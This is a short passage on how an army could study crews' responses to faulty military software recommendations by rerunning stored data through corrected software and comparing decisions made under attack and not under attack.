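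Testing what neither an exercise nor a laboratory can show would take evidence from war, where nobody could justify planting errors. But military software already has faults, and an army that discovers one could do what researchers did in Allegheny County and run the stored data through the corrected software to find which recommendations had been wrong. It could then compare how crews responded to those recommendations when they were under attack and when they were not. The army would need records of each recommendation, the evidence on the screen, the crew's decision and the time it took. It would also need to know what the target really was, which often remains uncertain in war.
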